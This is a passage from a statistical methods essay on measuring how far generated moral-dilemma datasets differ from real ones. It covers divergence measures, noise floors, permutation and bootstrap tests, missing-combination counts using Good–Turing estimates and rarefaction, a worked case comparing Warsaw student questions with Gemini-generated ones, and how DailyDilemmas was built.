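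But a category can easily be absent by chance. If a generator writes about privacy once in every 1,000 dilemmas, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no privacy dilemmas. Some researchers replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on which number they pick. In the earlier example, where extra honesty dilemmas took the place of the missing privacy ones, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives 0.69 bits, while 0.01% gives 1.09 bits.

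### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each set with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad m_i = \tfrac12(p_i+q_i)$$

The average share $m_i$ is above zero whenever either set contains the category, so the formula never divides by zero. The order of the sets makes no difference. In bits, the result lies between 0 and 1, and a category missing from one set adds half its share in the other, the same amount it adds to the total variation distance.

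In the running example, work makes up 12% of the real set, 40% of the generated set and 26% of the average. Its contribution is

$$\tfrac12\left(0.12\log_2\tfrac{0.12}{0.26} + 0.40\log_2\tfrac{0.40}{0.26}\right) = \tfrac12(-0.134+0.249) = 0.057$$

The same calculation for the other domains brings the total to 0.114 bits.

| Domain | Generated share ÷ real share | Part of total variation | Part of Jensen–Shannon (bits) |
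|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| Romance | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| Friends | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Work | 3.33 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Strangers | 1.88 | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| Total | | 0.350 | 0.114 |

Work accounts for 40% of the total variation distance and half of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The gap is 5 points larger for family than for romance, but the two contribute almost equally to the divergence because romance has lost a bigger fraction of its share.

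A guessing game helps to interpret both numbers. Someone flips a coin to choose a set, draws a dilemma from it and reveals only the domain. Before the domain is revealed, a guesser has one bit of uncertainty about which set was chosen. As DeDeo and colleagues explain, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount by which learning the domain reduces that uncertainty, here 0.114 bits. The total variation distance of 0.35 means that the best possible guesser is right (1 + 0.35)/2, or 67.5%, of the time.

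The two measures constrain each other. If $h(x)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, then

$$1 - h\!\left(\tfrac{1-\mathrm{TV}}{2}\right) \;\le\; \mathrm{JS} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}$$

A total variation distance of 0.35 is therefore compatible with any divergence from 0.09 to 0.35 bits.

The measures also respond differently to improvement. If a developer moved every generated share halfway to the real one, the total variation distance would halve, to 0.175, but the divergence would fall to 0.031 bits, little more than a quarter of what it was. A developer who reports only the divergence can therefore make a modest improvement sound dramatic. According to *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2026), the number of observations sufficient to tell two sources apart at a given error rate is proportional to one divided by the divergence,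 so telling the improved set from the real one would take nearly four times as many labels.

Anyone who compares published figures should check the units. Some researchers use natural logarithms, which turn 0.114 into 0.079. Others report the square root, which behaves like an ordinary distance. The square root of 0.114 is 0.34.

Results from other fields give some sense of what counts as a large divergence. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues, 2026) asked two language models for realistic answers to a health survey in Colorado and Mississippi, then compared them with the real answers. Averaged over 14 questions, the divergence was between 0.022 and 0.046 bits, depending on the model and state. It was largest for health insurance, at 0.129 bits, where both models greatly underestimated how many people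 had no coverage. The running example's 0.114 is close to that. However, the study told its models to match the real proportions, which few people do when they generate dilemmas.

### Where in a hierarchy the difference lies

The Jensen–Shannon divergence has one clear advantage over total variation. When a researcher merges categories, the divergence splits exactly into a part between the merged categories and a part within them. DeDeo and colleagues give the formula. If categories 2 and 3 become one,

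$$\mathrm{JS}_{\text{fine}} = \mathrm{JS}_{\text{merged}} + m_S\,\mathrm{JS}_{\text{within}}$$

where $m_S$ is the average share of the merged category in the two sets. The last term compares how each set divides its dilemmas between categories 2 and 3, and it weights the two sets by how much of the merged category each supplies.

Merging family and work in the running example reduces the divergence from 0.114 to 0.034 bits. The lost 0.080 bits, 70% of the original divergence, came from the difference in how the two sets divide their dilemmas between family and work. With a hierarchy like the one Chen and colleagues built, a researcher could calculate how much of the gap lies between the four broad groups of values and how much within them. Total variation also can't rise when categories merge, but the amount it falls has no such simple meaning.

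### Dilemmas with several labels

When dilemmas carry several labels, as in Yudkin and colleagues' study, the shares total more than 100% and neither formula applies directly. Rescaling the shares to total 100% can create a false gap. Suppose honesty is at stake in 40% of the dilemmas in each set. If the labeller assigns an average of two values to each real dilemma and 1.25 to each generated one, the shares total 200% and 125%. After rescaling, honesty's share is 20% in the real set and 32% in the generated set. Dividing each dilemma equally among its values can cause the same problem.

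It is safer to treat every value as its own yes-or-no question. The distance for honesty is the difference between the two sets' percentages, in this case zero. The researcher reports one difference per value, plus the average number of values per dilemma in each set. The average size of the differences can serve as a summary. If the labellers marked main values, the researcher can use those in either formula.

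Multiple labels also invalidate the ordinary chi-square test, the standard check for whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance, because it assumes that each dilemma is counted once. Koziol and Bilder (2014), in *MRCV*, describe a replacement and apply it to a survey of 279 pig farmers in Kansas, who could tick several contaminants they tested for and several ways of storing waste. The method calculates a chi-square statistic for each pair of answers, adds them up, and uses resampling to estimate how large the sum would be if the two questions were unrelated. Their software can also test a multiple-answer question against a single-answer one. For a dilemma, the single answer would be the set it belongs to.

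### A table of ratios beside the single number

A developer can't tell from a distance of 0.35 whether to add or remove family dilemmas, so researchers should publish a table with each category's count and share in both sets, and the ratio between the shares. In the running example, the share of work dilemmas in the generated set is 3.3 times their share in the real set, and the ratio for romance is 0.4. The ratio also makes large changes in small categories easier to see. A category whose share falls from 2% in the real set to 0.2% in the generated set adds only 0.009 to the total variation distance, even though its share has shrunk by 90%.

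*Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) takes a similar approach to learner essays. It reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of language error types in real and generated essays at each proficiency level, then lists which errors are too common or too rare in the generated ones.

Ratios from small counts are unreliable, so the table should include an interval for each ratio. A category with no generated dilemmas has a ratio of zero. If a category has no real dilemmas, its ratio is undefined and the table can report only the count. Each generator should also have its own table, because distortions can vary between models. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compared real cyberbullying conversations with ones from several language models and found different distortions in each.

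### The noise floor

Two random samples from the same source almost never have identical shares, so the distance between them is nearly always above zero. The average distance that chance alone would produce is the noise floor. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, with $K$ categories and samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ dilemmas, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{JS}] \approx \frac{K-1}{8\ln 2}\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)$$

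The formula follows from two facts. When the shares are close, the divergence in natural units is approximately

$$\frac18\sum_i \frac{(\hat p_i-\hat q_i)^2}{p_i}$$

where the hats mark shares measured in the samples. And for two samples from one source, the average squared difference in category $i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)(1/n_1+1/n_2)$. Dividing by $p_i$ leaves $1-p_i$, and adding that up over all $K$ categories gives $K-1$. The division by $\ln 2$ converts the result to bits.

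Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive the full distribution, a chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom multiplied by the same factors. From this, a researcher can calculate the value that chance would exceed only 5% of the time. For five domains and 1,000 dilemmas in each set, the floor is 0.0014 bits and the 5% threshold is 0.0034, both far below 0.114.

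| Categories | Real dilemmas | Generated dilemmas | Noise floor from the formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 domains | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 5 domains | 100 | 1,000 | 0.008 |
| 55 pairs of Schwartz's ten values | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.019 |
| 400 combinations of value conflict, domain and relationship | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.144 |

The value in the last row is higher than the divergence in the running example. A researcher who compared 1,000 real and 1,000 generated dilemmas over 400 cells and found a divergence of 0.15 bits would have no evidence of a difference.

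Generating more dilemmas reduces the noise only up to a point. With 100 real dilemmas and five domains, going from 1,000 generated dilemmas to a million would lower the floor only from 0.008 to 0.007, because the small real set causes most of the noise.

The formula becomes unreliable when many categories are nearly empty. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend it only when every category in both samples has an expected count of at least 5, and preferably when each sample has at least 400 items. The 400 cells average 2.5 dilemmas each. If they were all equally common, the formula would underestimate the floor, giving 0.144 bits when the true value is about 0.17. With thousands of categories that rarely occur, the formula overestimates the floor. For the 15,225 possible pairs of values at the second level of Chen and colleagues' hierarchy, it gives 5.5 bits, although the divergence can't exceed 1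 bit.

More data may also help less than the formula implies. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (Shade and Altmann, 2023) studies word frequencies, where a few words are very common and new rare ones keep appearing as a text gets longer. The part of the divergence due to chance then shrinks more slowly than one divided by the sample size. In one version of the model, halving that part takes four times as much text instead of twice as much. Combinations of values, domains and relationships could well follow a similar pattern.

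Total variation has a noise floor too, roughly

$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{TV}] \approx 0.4\,\sqrt{\tfrac1{n_1}+\tfrac1{n_2}}\;\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

For the running example with 1,000 dilemmas per set, it is about 0.03, nearly a tenth of the measured distance of 0.35. Small total variation distances therefore need particular care.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test finds the noise floor without a formula. It works for any measure and any number of categories.

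1. Calculate the distance between the two sets.
2. Pool all the dilemmas, shuffle them, and deal them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the distance between the new sets.
4. Repeat the shuffling perhaps 10,000 times.

The noise floor is the average of the shuffled distances. The *p*-value is the fraction of them that are at least as large as the real distance, the probability of getting a distance that large if both sets came from one source. The only precaution for dilemmas with several labels is to keep each dilemma's labels together during the shuffling. The function *mr.chisq.test* in the statistics program R does this.

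A gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Suppose the share of family dilemmas in a generated set is five percentage points too low, the share of work dilemmas is five points too high, and all other shares match the real ones. With 1,000 dilemmas in each set, the divergence would be about 0.004 bits, just over the threshold for significance at the 5% level. But the total variation distance would be only 0.05, and the invented model's score for loyalty would shift by only 2.5 points.

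With small samples, by contrast, a test can miss a real difference. In simulations, Karasan and Hekimoğlu compared samples from two bell curves a quarter of a standard deviation apart, which corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.10. A test based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence detected the difference 27% of the time with 200 items in each sample, 55% with 400 and 97% with 1,000. With only 200 real dilemmas, finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the generated set is realistic.

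### When many dilemmas share a source

The formula and the basic permutation test both assume that every dilemma is an independent draw. Generated sets often violate this assumption because a developer may request ten dilemmas from one seed, the piece of material the model bases a dilemma on. If the seed is about an office, all ten will probably get the label "work". The real set can have the same problem when one person wrote several posts.

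Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how confidence intervals on a mathematics test are affected when problems share templates. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the model's true score 99% of the time when 100 problems came from 100 templates, but 51% of the time when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per source and $\rho$ is how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Qiu found a $\rho$ of 0.74 for whether a model solved variants of the same template. If the labels of dilemmas from one seed were equally alike, 1,000 dilemmas from 100 seeds would have a design effect of 7.7 and provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. The noise floor for comparing them with 1,000 independent real dilemmas across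 five domains would rise from 0.001 to 0.006 bits.

To get a confidence interval that allows for this, a researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples whole sources.

1. Draw seeds at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the generated set, and keep every dilemma from each seed drawn.
2. Do the same for the real set, with authors or discussion threads instead of seeds.
3. Calculate the distance between the two resampled sets.
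4. Repeat thousands of times, and use the spread of the results for the interval.

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) used this kind of bootstrap with 20,000 resamples of 29 tasks, keeping all versions of a task together. In Qiu's experiment, resampling whole templates raised the coverage from 51% to 85% with ten templates, and from 69% to 93% with twenty. With very few sources there is almost nothing to resample, so on a set of coding tasks from two software projects, the interval contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one project it never did. A generated set should therefore come from at least several dozen seeds.

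Bootstrap distances are also biased upward, because resampling adds noise to samples that are already noisy. DeDeo and colleagues correct for this by assuming that resampling inflates the distance by about as much as the original sampling did. If the measured divergence is 0.114 and the resampled ones average 0.116, the corrected estimate is 0.112. A resampled distance is practically never zero, so an uncorrected interval will exclude zero even when the two sources are identical, and it can't replace the permutation test. In the permutation test, a researcher can avoid the clustering problem by keeping one randomly chosen dilemma per seed and one per author.

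None of these methods allows for labelling errors. Sampling noise tends to make the sets look further apart, while labelling errors that affect both sets equally make them look closer.

### A worked case: questions from students

The clearest published example of the whole procedure concerns a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology that answers students' questions on topics such as timetables and scholarships. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from the faculty's web pages with 322 real ones. The real questions came from a survey of 89 students, who listed things they had recently needed to know about their studies.

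Two people who knew the faculty's website well read the real questions and drew up categories from them. They froze the list, which had 18 categories, before labelling the generated questions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares was 0.203 bits, higher than for any question in Anderson and colleagues' survey comparison. These are the largest differences that Kucia and Gawlik report:

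| Category | Real questions | Generated questions | Generated ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 8.3% | 0.3 |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | 0% | 0 |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% | 4.4 |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% | 5 |

The thesis ratio is based on only four real questions, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 14. The shortages in the first two rows are much better established. They add up to 26 percentage points, so the total variation distance is at least 0.26. The divergence of 0.203 bits means that distance is at most 0.52.

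Kucia and Gawlik tested whether the difference in size between the sets could explain the gap. They drew 1,000 random subsamples of 165 generated questions, to match the number of real questions that had an answer on a particular page, and compared each subsample with the full generated set. The average divergence was 0.016 bits, with a 95% range from 0.007 to 0.031.

The noise-floor formula reproduces this result after one change. Each subsample is part of the set it is being compared with, so the two resemble each other more than independent samples would, and the second fraction has to be subtracted instead of added. The generated questions fall into 17 categories, which gives

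$$\frac{16}{8\ln 2}\left(\frac1{165}-\frac1{1851}\right) = 0.016 \text{ bits}$$

The matching chi-square distribution gives a 95% range from 0.007 to 0.029, also very close to what they found.

The main comparison used 18 categories and all 322 real questions, so its floor is slightly different from that figure. The original formula gives 0.011 bits. Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that the 322 questions aren't independent, because each student supplied between three and four on average. Even if each student's questions all fell in one category, leaving effectively only 89 independent questions, the floor would be about 0.036 bits, so the gap of 0.203 bits is far too large to be chance.

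The labels are a weaker point. Only one person labelled each question, so nobody knows how often the two labellers would have disagreed. The categories also came only from the real questions, so subjects that appeared only in the generated questions had no category of their own, which could have hidden part of the gap.

Kucia and Gawlik then tested how well three search systems found the right page. Two used embeddings, and the third was a hybrid of embeddings and keyword matching.

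| System | Right page in top five, generated questions | Right page in top five, real questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Embeddings, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

A developer who had only the generated questions would have chosen the hybrid. On the real questions, the hybrid was no more accurate than the ChromaDB system and took eight times as long. The gap between 52.7% and 54.5% is three questions out of 165, which is too small to favor any of the three systems on accuracy. None of them beat the program that always returns the five most requested pages, whatever the question.

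Differences in category probably don't explain why the generated questions were misleading here. Accuracy was still lower on the real questions after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for category, and it was lower in six of the seven largest shared categories. They attribute the hybrid's advantage to question length, since keyword matching works better with more words and generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for real ones. A developer who had matched the category shares to the real ones but left the questions long would probably still have chosen the wrong system.

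### No such comparison exists for dilemmas

A search of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no published study that labels generated and real dilemmas with the same categories and reports the distance between them. Several studies come close in some respects.

Chiu and colleagues write that their generated dilemmas closely reflect the ones people encounter, but they base this on a check against Reddit posts, which doesn't measure the distance between two sets of shares. Russo and colleagues used one list of values to label the reasons people and models gave for judging the same posts, rather than to compare two sets of dilemmas. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains models on generated dilemmas and on 156 of 185 dilemmas extracted from literature. It also counts the competing values in all 185 literary dilemmas and finds compassion the most frequent, but their largest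 source is *Les Misérables*, which is no guide to what people ask about today.

Other researchers check each scenario separately. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), three language models rated the realism of 144 generated scenarios from 1 to 3, and their averages were between 2.88 and 2.97. Such ratings can weed out absurd scenarios, but they don't measure how closely the mix of dilemmas matches real life. A thousand realistic dilemmas about whistleblowing would still be a poor sample of everyday dilemmas.

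Variety doesn't make a set of dilemmas match real ones either. *D2VBench* spreads its dilemmas evenly over 158 values to cover as many situations as possible. Real dilemmas are spread very unevenly, at least on the verdict forum, so a set with equal coverage is almost certain to differ from them.

Sampling noise would be small enough for a useful first comparison. DailyDilemmas has 1,360 dilemmas. If researchers drew the same number of random posts from the verdict forum and gave every dilemma in both sets one main type from Yudkin and colleagues' list of 29, the noise floor would be about 0.007 bits. With samples of that size, even a measured gap a tenth as large as the one between the Warsaw students and Gemini Notebook would be statistically significant.

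## Counting missing combinations

A real and a generated set of dilemmas can have the same share of dilemmas in every category and still combine the categories differently, and the generated set may lack some combinations. In an invented example, 30% of the dilemmas in each set are about honesty and 70% about care, while 60% are about family and 40% about work.

| Combination | Real set | Generated set |
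|---|---|---|
| Honesty, family | 20% | 30% |
| Honesty, work | 10% | 0% |
| Care, family | 40% | 30% |
| Care, work | 30% | 40% |

The distance between the real and generated sets is zero when values and domains are measured separately. Yet one in ten real dilemmas is about honesty at work, and none of the generated ones are.

Comparing the lists two at a time can still miss absent combinations. Suppose a real set is spread evenly over the eight combinations of honesty or care, family or work, and an older or younger person. A generated set might contain only four of these, in equal numbers: honesty with an older relative, honesty with a younger colleague, care for a younger relative and care for an older colleague. Every pair of labels from different lists, such as "honesty" and "work", then has a 25% share in both sets, even though the generated set lacks half of the full combinations.

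### Three counts on one grid

A scheme with ten values, five domains and six relationships has 300 possible combinations if each dilemma gets one main value. Suppose a researcher labels 340 real dilemmas and 1,360 generated ones, the number in DailyDilemmas. The real dilemmas fall into 170 combinations, the generated ones fall into 210, and 142 combinations contain both kinds.

| Count | Definition | Invented result |
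|---|---|---|
| Missing cells | Cells with real dilemmas and no generated ones | 28 |
| Missing share | Fraction of real dilemmas that fall in missing cells | 51 of 340, or 15% |
| Generated-only cells | Cells with generated dilemmas and no real ones | 68 |

The missing share is usually more informative than the number of missing cells, because the count treats a cell with one real dilemma the same as a cell with six. Suppose 22 of the 28 missing cells hold one real dilemma each, and the other six hold 29 between them. If the developer filled the 22 small cells, six missing cells would remain, with a missing share of 8.5%. Filling the six larger cells instead would leave 22 missing cells, but the missing share would be lower, at 6.5%.

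A missing share of 15% also means the total variation distance over the full grid is at least 0.15, since that distance is the largest difference in share for any group of cells.

### Why a cell is empty

A cell can lack generated dilemmas for four reasons, and only one of them is a fault in the generator.

| Reason | Real dilemmas in the cell | If the developer keeps generating |
|---|---|---|
| The definitions rule it out | None, apart from labelling errors | It stays empty |
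| The situation is rare in life | Few or none | It fills slowly, if at all |
| Chance | Usually few | It fills at about the expected rate |
| The generator avoids it | Possibly many | It stays empty or nearly so |

If a scheme defines "romance" as dilemmas between partners, romance with a manager is impossible, because someone who is dating their manager gets the label "partner". If that combination appears among the missing ones, a labeller has made a mistake. Definitions can also make a combination rare without ruling it out. Yudkin and colleagues expected violations of public norms to be less common among people who are close, because of what a public norm is.

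A generator may produce no dilemmas for a cell because of its prompt, its seeds or a tendency not to write about the subject. The developer's filters can have the same effect if they remove rare values after generation.

### How often chance leaves a cell empty

If a cell's true share is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent dilemmas all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a set of 1,360:

| True share of the cell | Expected dilemmas | Chance of an empty cell |
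|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 0.2% | 2.7 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 6.8 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 13.6 | about one in a million |

In a large grid, even a perfect generator will have missing cells. Suppose 100 of the 300 cells each account for 0.1% of the dilemmas in both sources, and the others are impossible or too common to miss. With 1,360 dilemmas in each set, about 26 of the 100 cells would have no generated dilemmas. About 19 of those would have at least one real dilemma and so would count as missing. Together they would hold about 2.6% of the real set.

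With 13,600 real dilemmas, nearly all 26 combinations would count as missing, even though the generated set hasn't changed. The missing share would still be about 2.6%, which is another reason to prefer it to the count.

Cells are much more likely to be empty by chance when dilemmas share seeds. If the 1,360 dilemmas came from 136 seeds, and all ten dilemmas from a seed fell in the same cell, a cell with a true share of 0.1% would be empty 87% of the time instead of 26%.

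### What zero cases can show

The same formula gives an upper limit on how common an unseen case could be. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have had no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. For an empty cell in a set of 1,360, the upper 95% limit is 0.22%. *Missing data as data* makes the general point that a count of zero in a large sample shows that something is rare, though it can't prove that it never happens.

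The rule applies to the Warsaw student questions in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*. The generator produced no academic calendar questions among 1,851, so its rate is probably below 0.16%, compared with 7.5% among real questions. Chance can't explain this gap, and neither can a lack of source material, since the labellers could match every real calendar question to a single page. However, the generator ran on its default settings, so a different prompt might have produced some calendar questions.

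The rule can mislead when researchers apply it to many cells at once. In the invented comparison, 90 of the 300 cells have no generated dilemmas. Adding up their 90 limits of 0.22% would suggest that these cells could make up 20% of what the generator writes, which is far too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits compounds the pessimism in this way.

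The 0.22% limit applies to the combined share of a group of cells if the researcher chose the group in advance (every cell that involves a manager, for example), but not if the researcher chose the cells because they were empty. In the example with 100 rare cells, the 26 empty ones have a combined true share of 2.6%, twelve times the limit.

### The Good–Turing estimate

A better way to estimate the combined share of all the unseen cells is to count the cells that contain exactly one dilemma. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, worked this out for animal species, and credited the formula to Alan Turing. If $n_1$ is the number of species that appear exactly once in a sample of $N$ animals, the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species is approximately

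$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

The next animal belongs to a new species exactly when, once added to the sample, it is the only one of its species there. The order of the animals is arbitrary, so any of them could equally well have been the last. The chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is therefore about the same as the fraction of animals in the sample that are the only one of their species.

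*Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (Gale and Sampson, 1995) gives an example from speech research. In a sample of 30,902 sound sequences, 120 kinds occurred only once. Dividing 120 by 30,902 gives 0.0039, so about 39 of the next 10,000 sequences should be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate doesn't show how many unseen kinds there are or how common each one is.

Suppose 34 cells in the invented comparison contain exactly one generated dilemma. The estimated chance that the next generated dilemma would land in a cell the generated set hasn't reached is then 34/1,360, or 2.5%. If the real dilemmas came from the same source, each would have about the same chance, so the missing share would be about 2.5%, or eight or nine of the 340 real dilemmas. The actual number is 51, so chance explains only a small part of the gap. A permutation test, which recalculates the missing share after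 each shuffle, would show how much it can vary by chance.

Some of the empty cells would fill if the developer kept generating dilemmas. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) estimates the minimum number of unseen kinds by dividing the square of the number of kinds that appear once by twice the number that appear twice. With 34 cells containing one generated dilemma, if 22 contain two, the result is 34²/44, or about 26. The generator could probably reach at least 26 of the 90 empty cells with the same prompt and enough attempts.

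A researcher can also use the estimate to avoid reading too much into generated-only cells. Suppose 85 cells contain exactly one real dilemma. The estimated unseen share for the real set is then 85/340, or 25%. If the 68 generated-only cells hold 300 generated dilemmas, they account for 22% of the generated set, which is no more than a small real set would leave unmatched by chance. These cells are therefore not evidence that the generator produces situations people don't face.

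*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the Good–Turing estimate to training data and restates guarantees of the estimate's accuracy. These guarantees hold whatever the shares are, as long as the draws are independent. Dilemmas generated from the same seed are not independent, so the estimate can be badly wrong. If each seed always produces ten dilemmas in the same cell, no cell contains exactly one, and the estimate is zero even if the generator could still write dilemmas in new cells. Keeping one dilemma per seed avoids this, as it does in a permutation test.

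### Comparing sets of equal size

In the invented comparison, the generated set fills 210 cells and the real set fills 170. The higher count may not mean that the generator covers more situations, because the generated set is four times as large and larger sets nearly always fill more cells. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in two collections. Their standard remedy is rarefaction, which estimates how many species a random part of the larger collection would contain. Gotelli and Colwell (2001), in *Quantifying biodiversity*, trace it to a 1968 study of seabed animals by Sanders, who proposed reducing every collection to the size of the smallest.

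A computer can draw the smaller samples at random, but there is also an exact formula. If $N_i$ of the $N$ generated dilemmas are in cell $i$, a random sample of $n$ will on average fill

$$\sum_i \left[1 - \binom{N-N_i}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}\right]$$

cells. The fraction is the chance that the sample misses the cell completely. Here is the calculation for a random 340 of the 1,360 generated dilemmas:

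| Generated dilemmas in the cell | Number of cells | Chance that the sample includes the cell | Expected cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 25% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 22 | 44% | 9.6 |
| 3 | 16 | 58% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 70 | 76% | 53.4 |
| 13 | 68 | 98% | 66.4 |
| Total | 210 | | 147 |

When the sets are the same size, the generated set fills about 147 cells and the real set fills 170, so the generator covers fewer situations. Comparing two generators also requires sets of equal size, since the larger set will usually have fewer missing cells even if its generator is no better.

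Gotelli and Colwell describe several ways in which rarefaction can mislead. With very small samples, all collections look alike. The ranking of two collections can change with the sample size, so it's worth repeating the calculation at several sizes. When similar items occur in clusters, drawing items one at a time overestimates how many kinds a smaller sampling effort would have found. If dilemmas share seeds, the researcher should therefore draw all the dilemmas from each selected seed together.

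*On species richness and rarefaction* describes an alternative that compares samples at equal completeness instead of equal size. The Good–Turing estimate is that the real set is 75% complete and the generated set 97.5%. The researcher would shrink the generated set until it was also 75% complete, meaning that a quarter of its dilemmas were alone in their cells, and then compare how many cells each set filled.

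Generating more questions doesn't necessarily fill the missing cells. Kucia and Gawlik found that a random 165 of their generated questions covered 93% of the 17 categories that the full set reached. The other 1,686 added only about one category on average.

### Entries that don't belong

These calculations all assume that each dilemma is in the right cell. If a labeller has a 0.5% chance of wrongly assigning each of 1,360 dilemmas to a cell that should be empty, the cell will contain about seven misplaced dilemmas on average, and the chance that it still looks empty is about 0.1%.

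An error rate of 0.5% is realistic for a cell next to a well-filled one. In the test by Chetvergov and colleagues, models mistook universalism for benevolence 29.5% of the time. If a generated set had 23 dilemmas about universalism at work with a manager, models with that error rate would put about seven of them in the cell for benevolence at work with a manager, so a generator that never wrote about benevolence in that setting would appear to cover it.

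Smaller labelling errors spread over the whole grid also hide missing combinations. If a labeller gets each of the three labels right 90% of the time, independently, only 73% of dilemmas end up in the correct cell. If the other 27%, about 369 generated dilemmas, were spread evenly over the rest of the grid, they would put at least one misplaced dilemma in about 71% of the cells that should be empty.

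Errors in the real set instead add false missing cells. At the same error rate, about 92 of the 340 real dilemmas would be in the wrong cells. Some would land in cells that no real dilemma belongs in, and any of those without generated dilemmas would count as missing. Even if the two kinds of error left the number of missing cells about right, the list could still include the wrong ones.

Biologists who identify microbes from DNA face a similar problem, because a misread sequence can look like a new species. According to Chiu and Chao, such errors can push the share of species seen only once above 60% of those in a sample. This inflates the Good–Turing estimate. With dilemmas, the same inflation could lead a researcher to attribute a real gap between two sets to chance. Chiu and Chao discard the observed number of species seen once and estimate it from the numbers seen two, three and four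 times. With dilemmas, a person can instead reread the 34 that are alone in their cells.

In the invented comparison, the 22 missing cells that contain only one real dilemma each could all result from labelling errors. Leaving them out would lower the missing share from 15% to 8.5%, which is still well above the 2.5% expected by chance.

### Which missing cells to report

A researcher can publish the overall missing share with its chance level, but should name a particular cell as missing only after three checks.

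1. Require a minimum number of real dilemmas. A reasonable rule is at least five, and enough that a generated set with the same shares would be expected to have at least nine in that cell. With an expected count of nine, an empty cell would occur by chance about once in 8,000 times, so false alarms would be unlikely even across 300 cells.
2. Have people read the dilemmas in cells near zero. They should read the real dilemmas in each candidate cell to confirm that they belong there. They should also read the generated ones in any cell that has enough real dilemmas but ten or fewer generated ones, since all of those could be spurious.
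3. Ask the generator for the missing case directly, perhaps 60 times, and label the results in the same way as the rest.

Suppose the six larger missing cells in the example hold 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 real dilemmas. Four of these cells pass the first check, because five out of 340 corresponds to 20 out of 1,360. With 10,000 real dilemmas and the same generated set, the minimum would rise from five to 67. Yudkin and colleagues similarly limited their table of relationships and dilemma types to relationship words that appeared in more than 0.1% of posts, so that every cell would have enough posts.

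The direct request helps distinguish a generator that can't or won't write about a situation from one that wasn't asked to. If most of the 60 attempts produce dilemmas in the right cell, the original prompt or seeds are the likely cause of the gap. If the model refuses, or keeps changing a lie to a manager into a lie to a friend, changing the seeds alone probably won't be enough. With no successes in 60 attempts, the upper limit on the model's success rate is 5%.

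## Building generators on real material

A developer can give a generator real material, hoping its dilemmas will resemble the ones people face. The seed can be a whole forum post, a one-line description of an action or just the name of a value. The less the seed contains, the more the model has to make up, and the more the finished set depends on the model's tendencies.

### How GPT-4 wrote DailyDilemmas

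DailyDilemmas, a set that several later studies reuse, started from one-line actions. Chiu and colleagues had GPT-4 expand each action in stages.

1. Choose the seeds. The researchers sampled actions from Social Chemistry, a 2020 collection of everyday behaviour based on Reddit posts. Each action has an estimate of how many people would agree on a judgment of it, and they picked actions at 50% or between 75% and 90%. One of these was "When you don't like a certain food, eating it."
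2. Write the dilemma. GPT-4 turned each action into three sentences: a background, a conflict and a question with two answers. Here, a friend serves a dinner guest a dish the guest dislikes. The friend has put a lot of effort into it. Should the guest force it down or admit to not liking it?
3. Imagine what could go wrong. GPT-4 wrote an 80-word story of bad consequences for each action. The guest who eats the dish gets food poisoning and the friend feels guilty. The guest who refuses hurts the friend's feelings and spoils the evening.
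4. List the people affected. The guest and the friend are directly affected, the other guests and the health workers indirectly.
5. Name the values. For eating, GPT-4 listed respect for the friend's effort, self-sacrifice and care, among others. For refusing, the list included honesty and authenticity.

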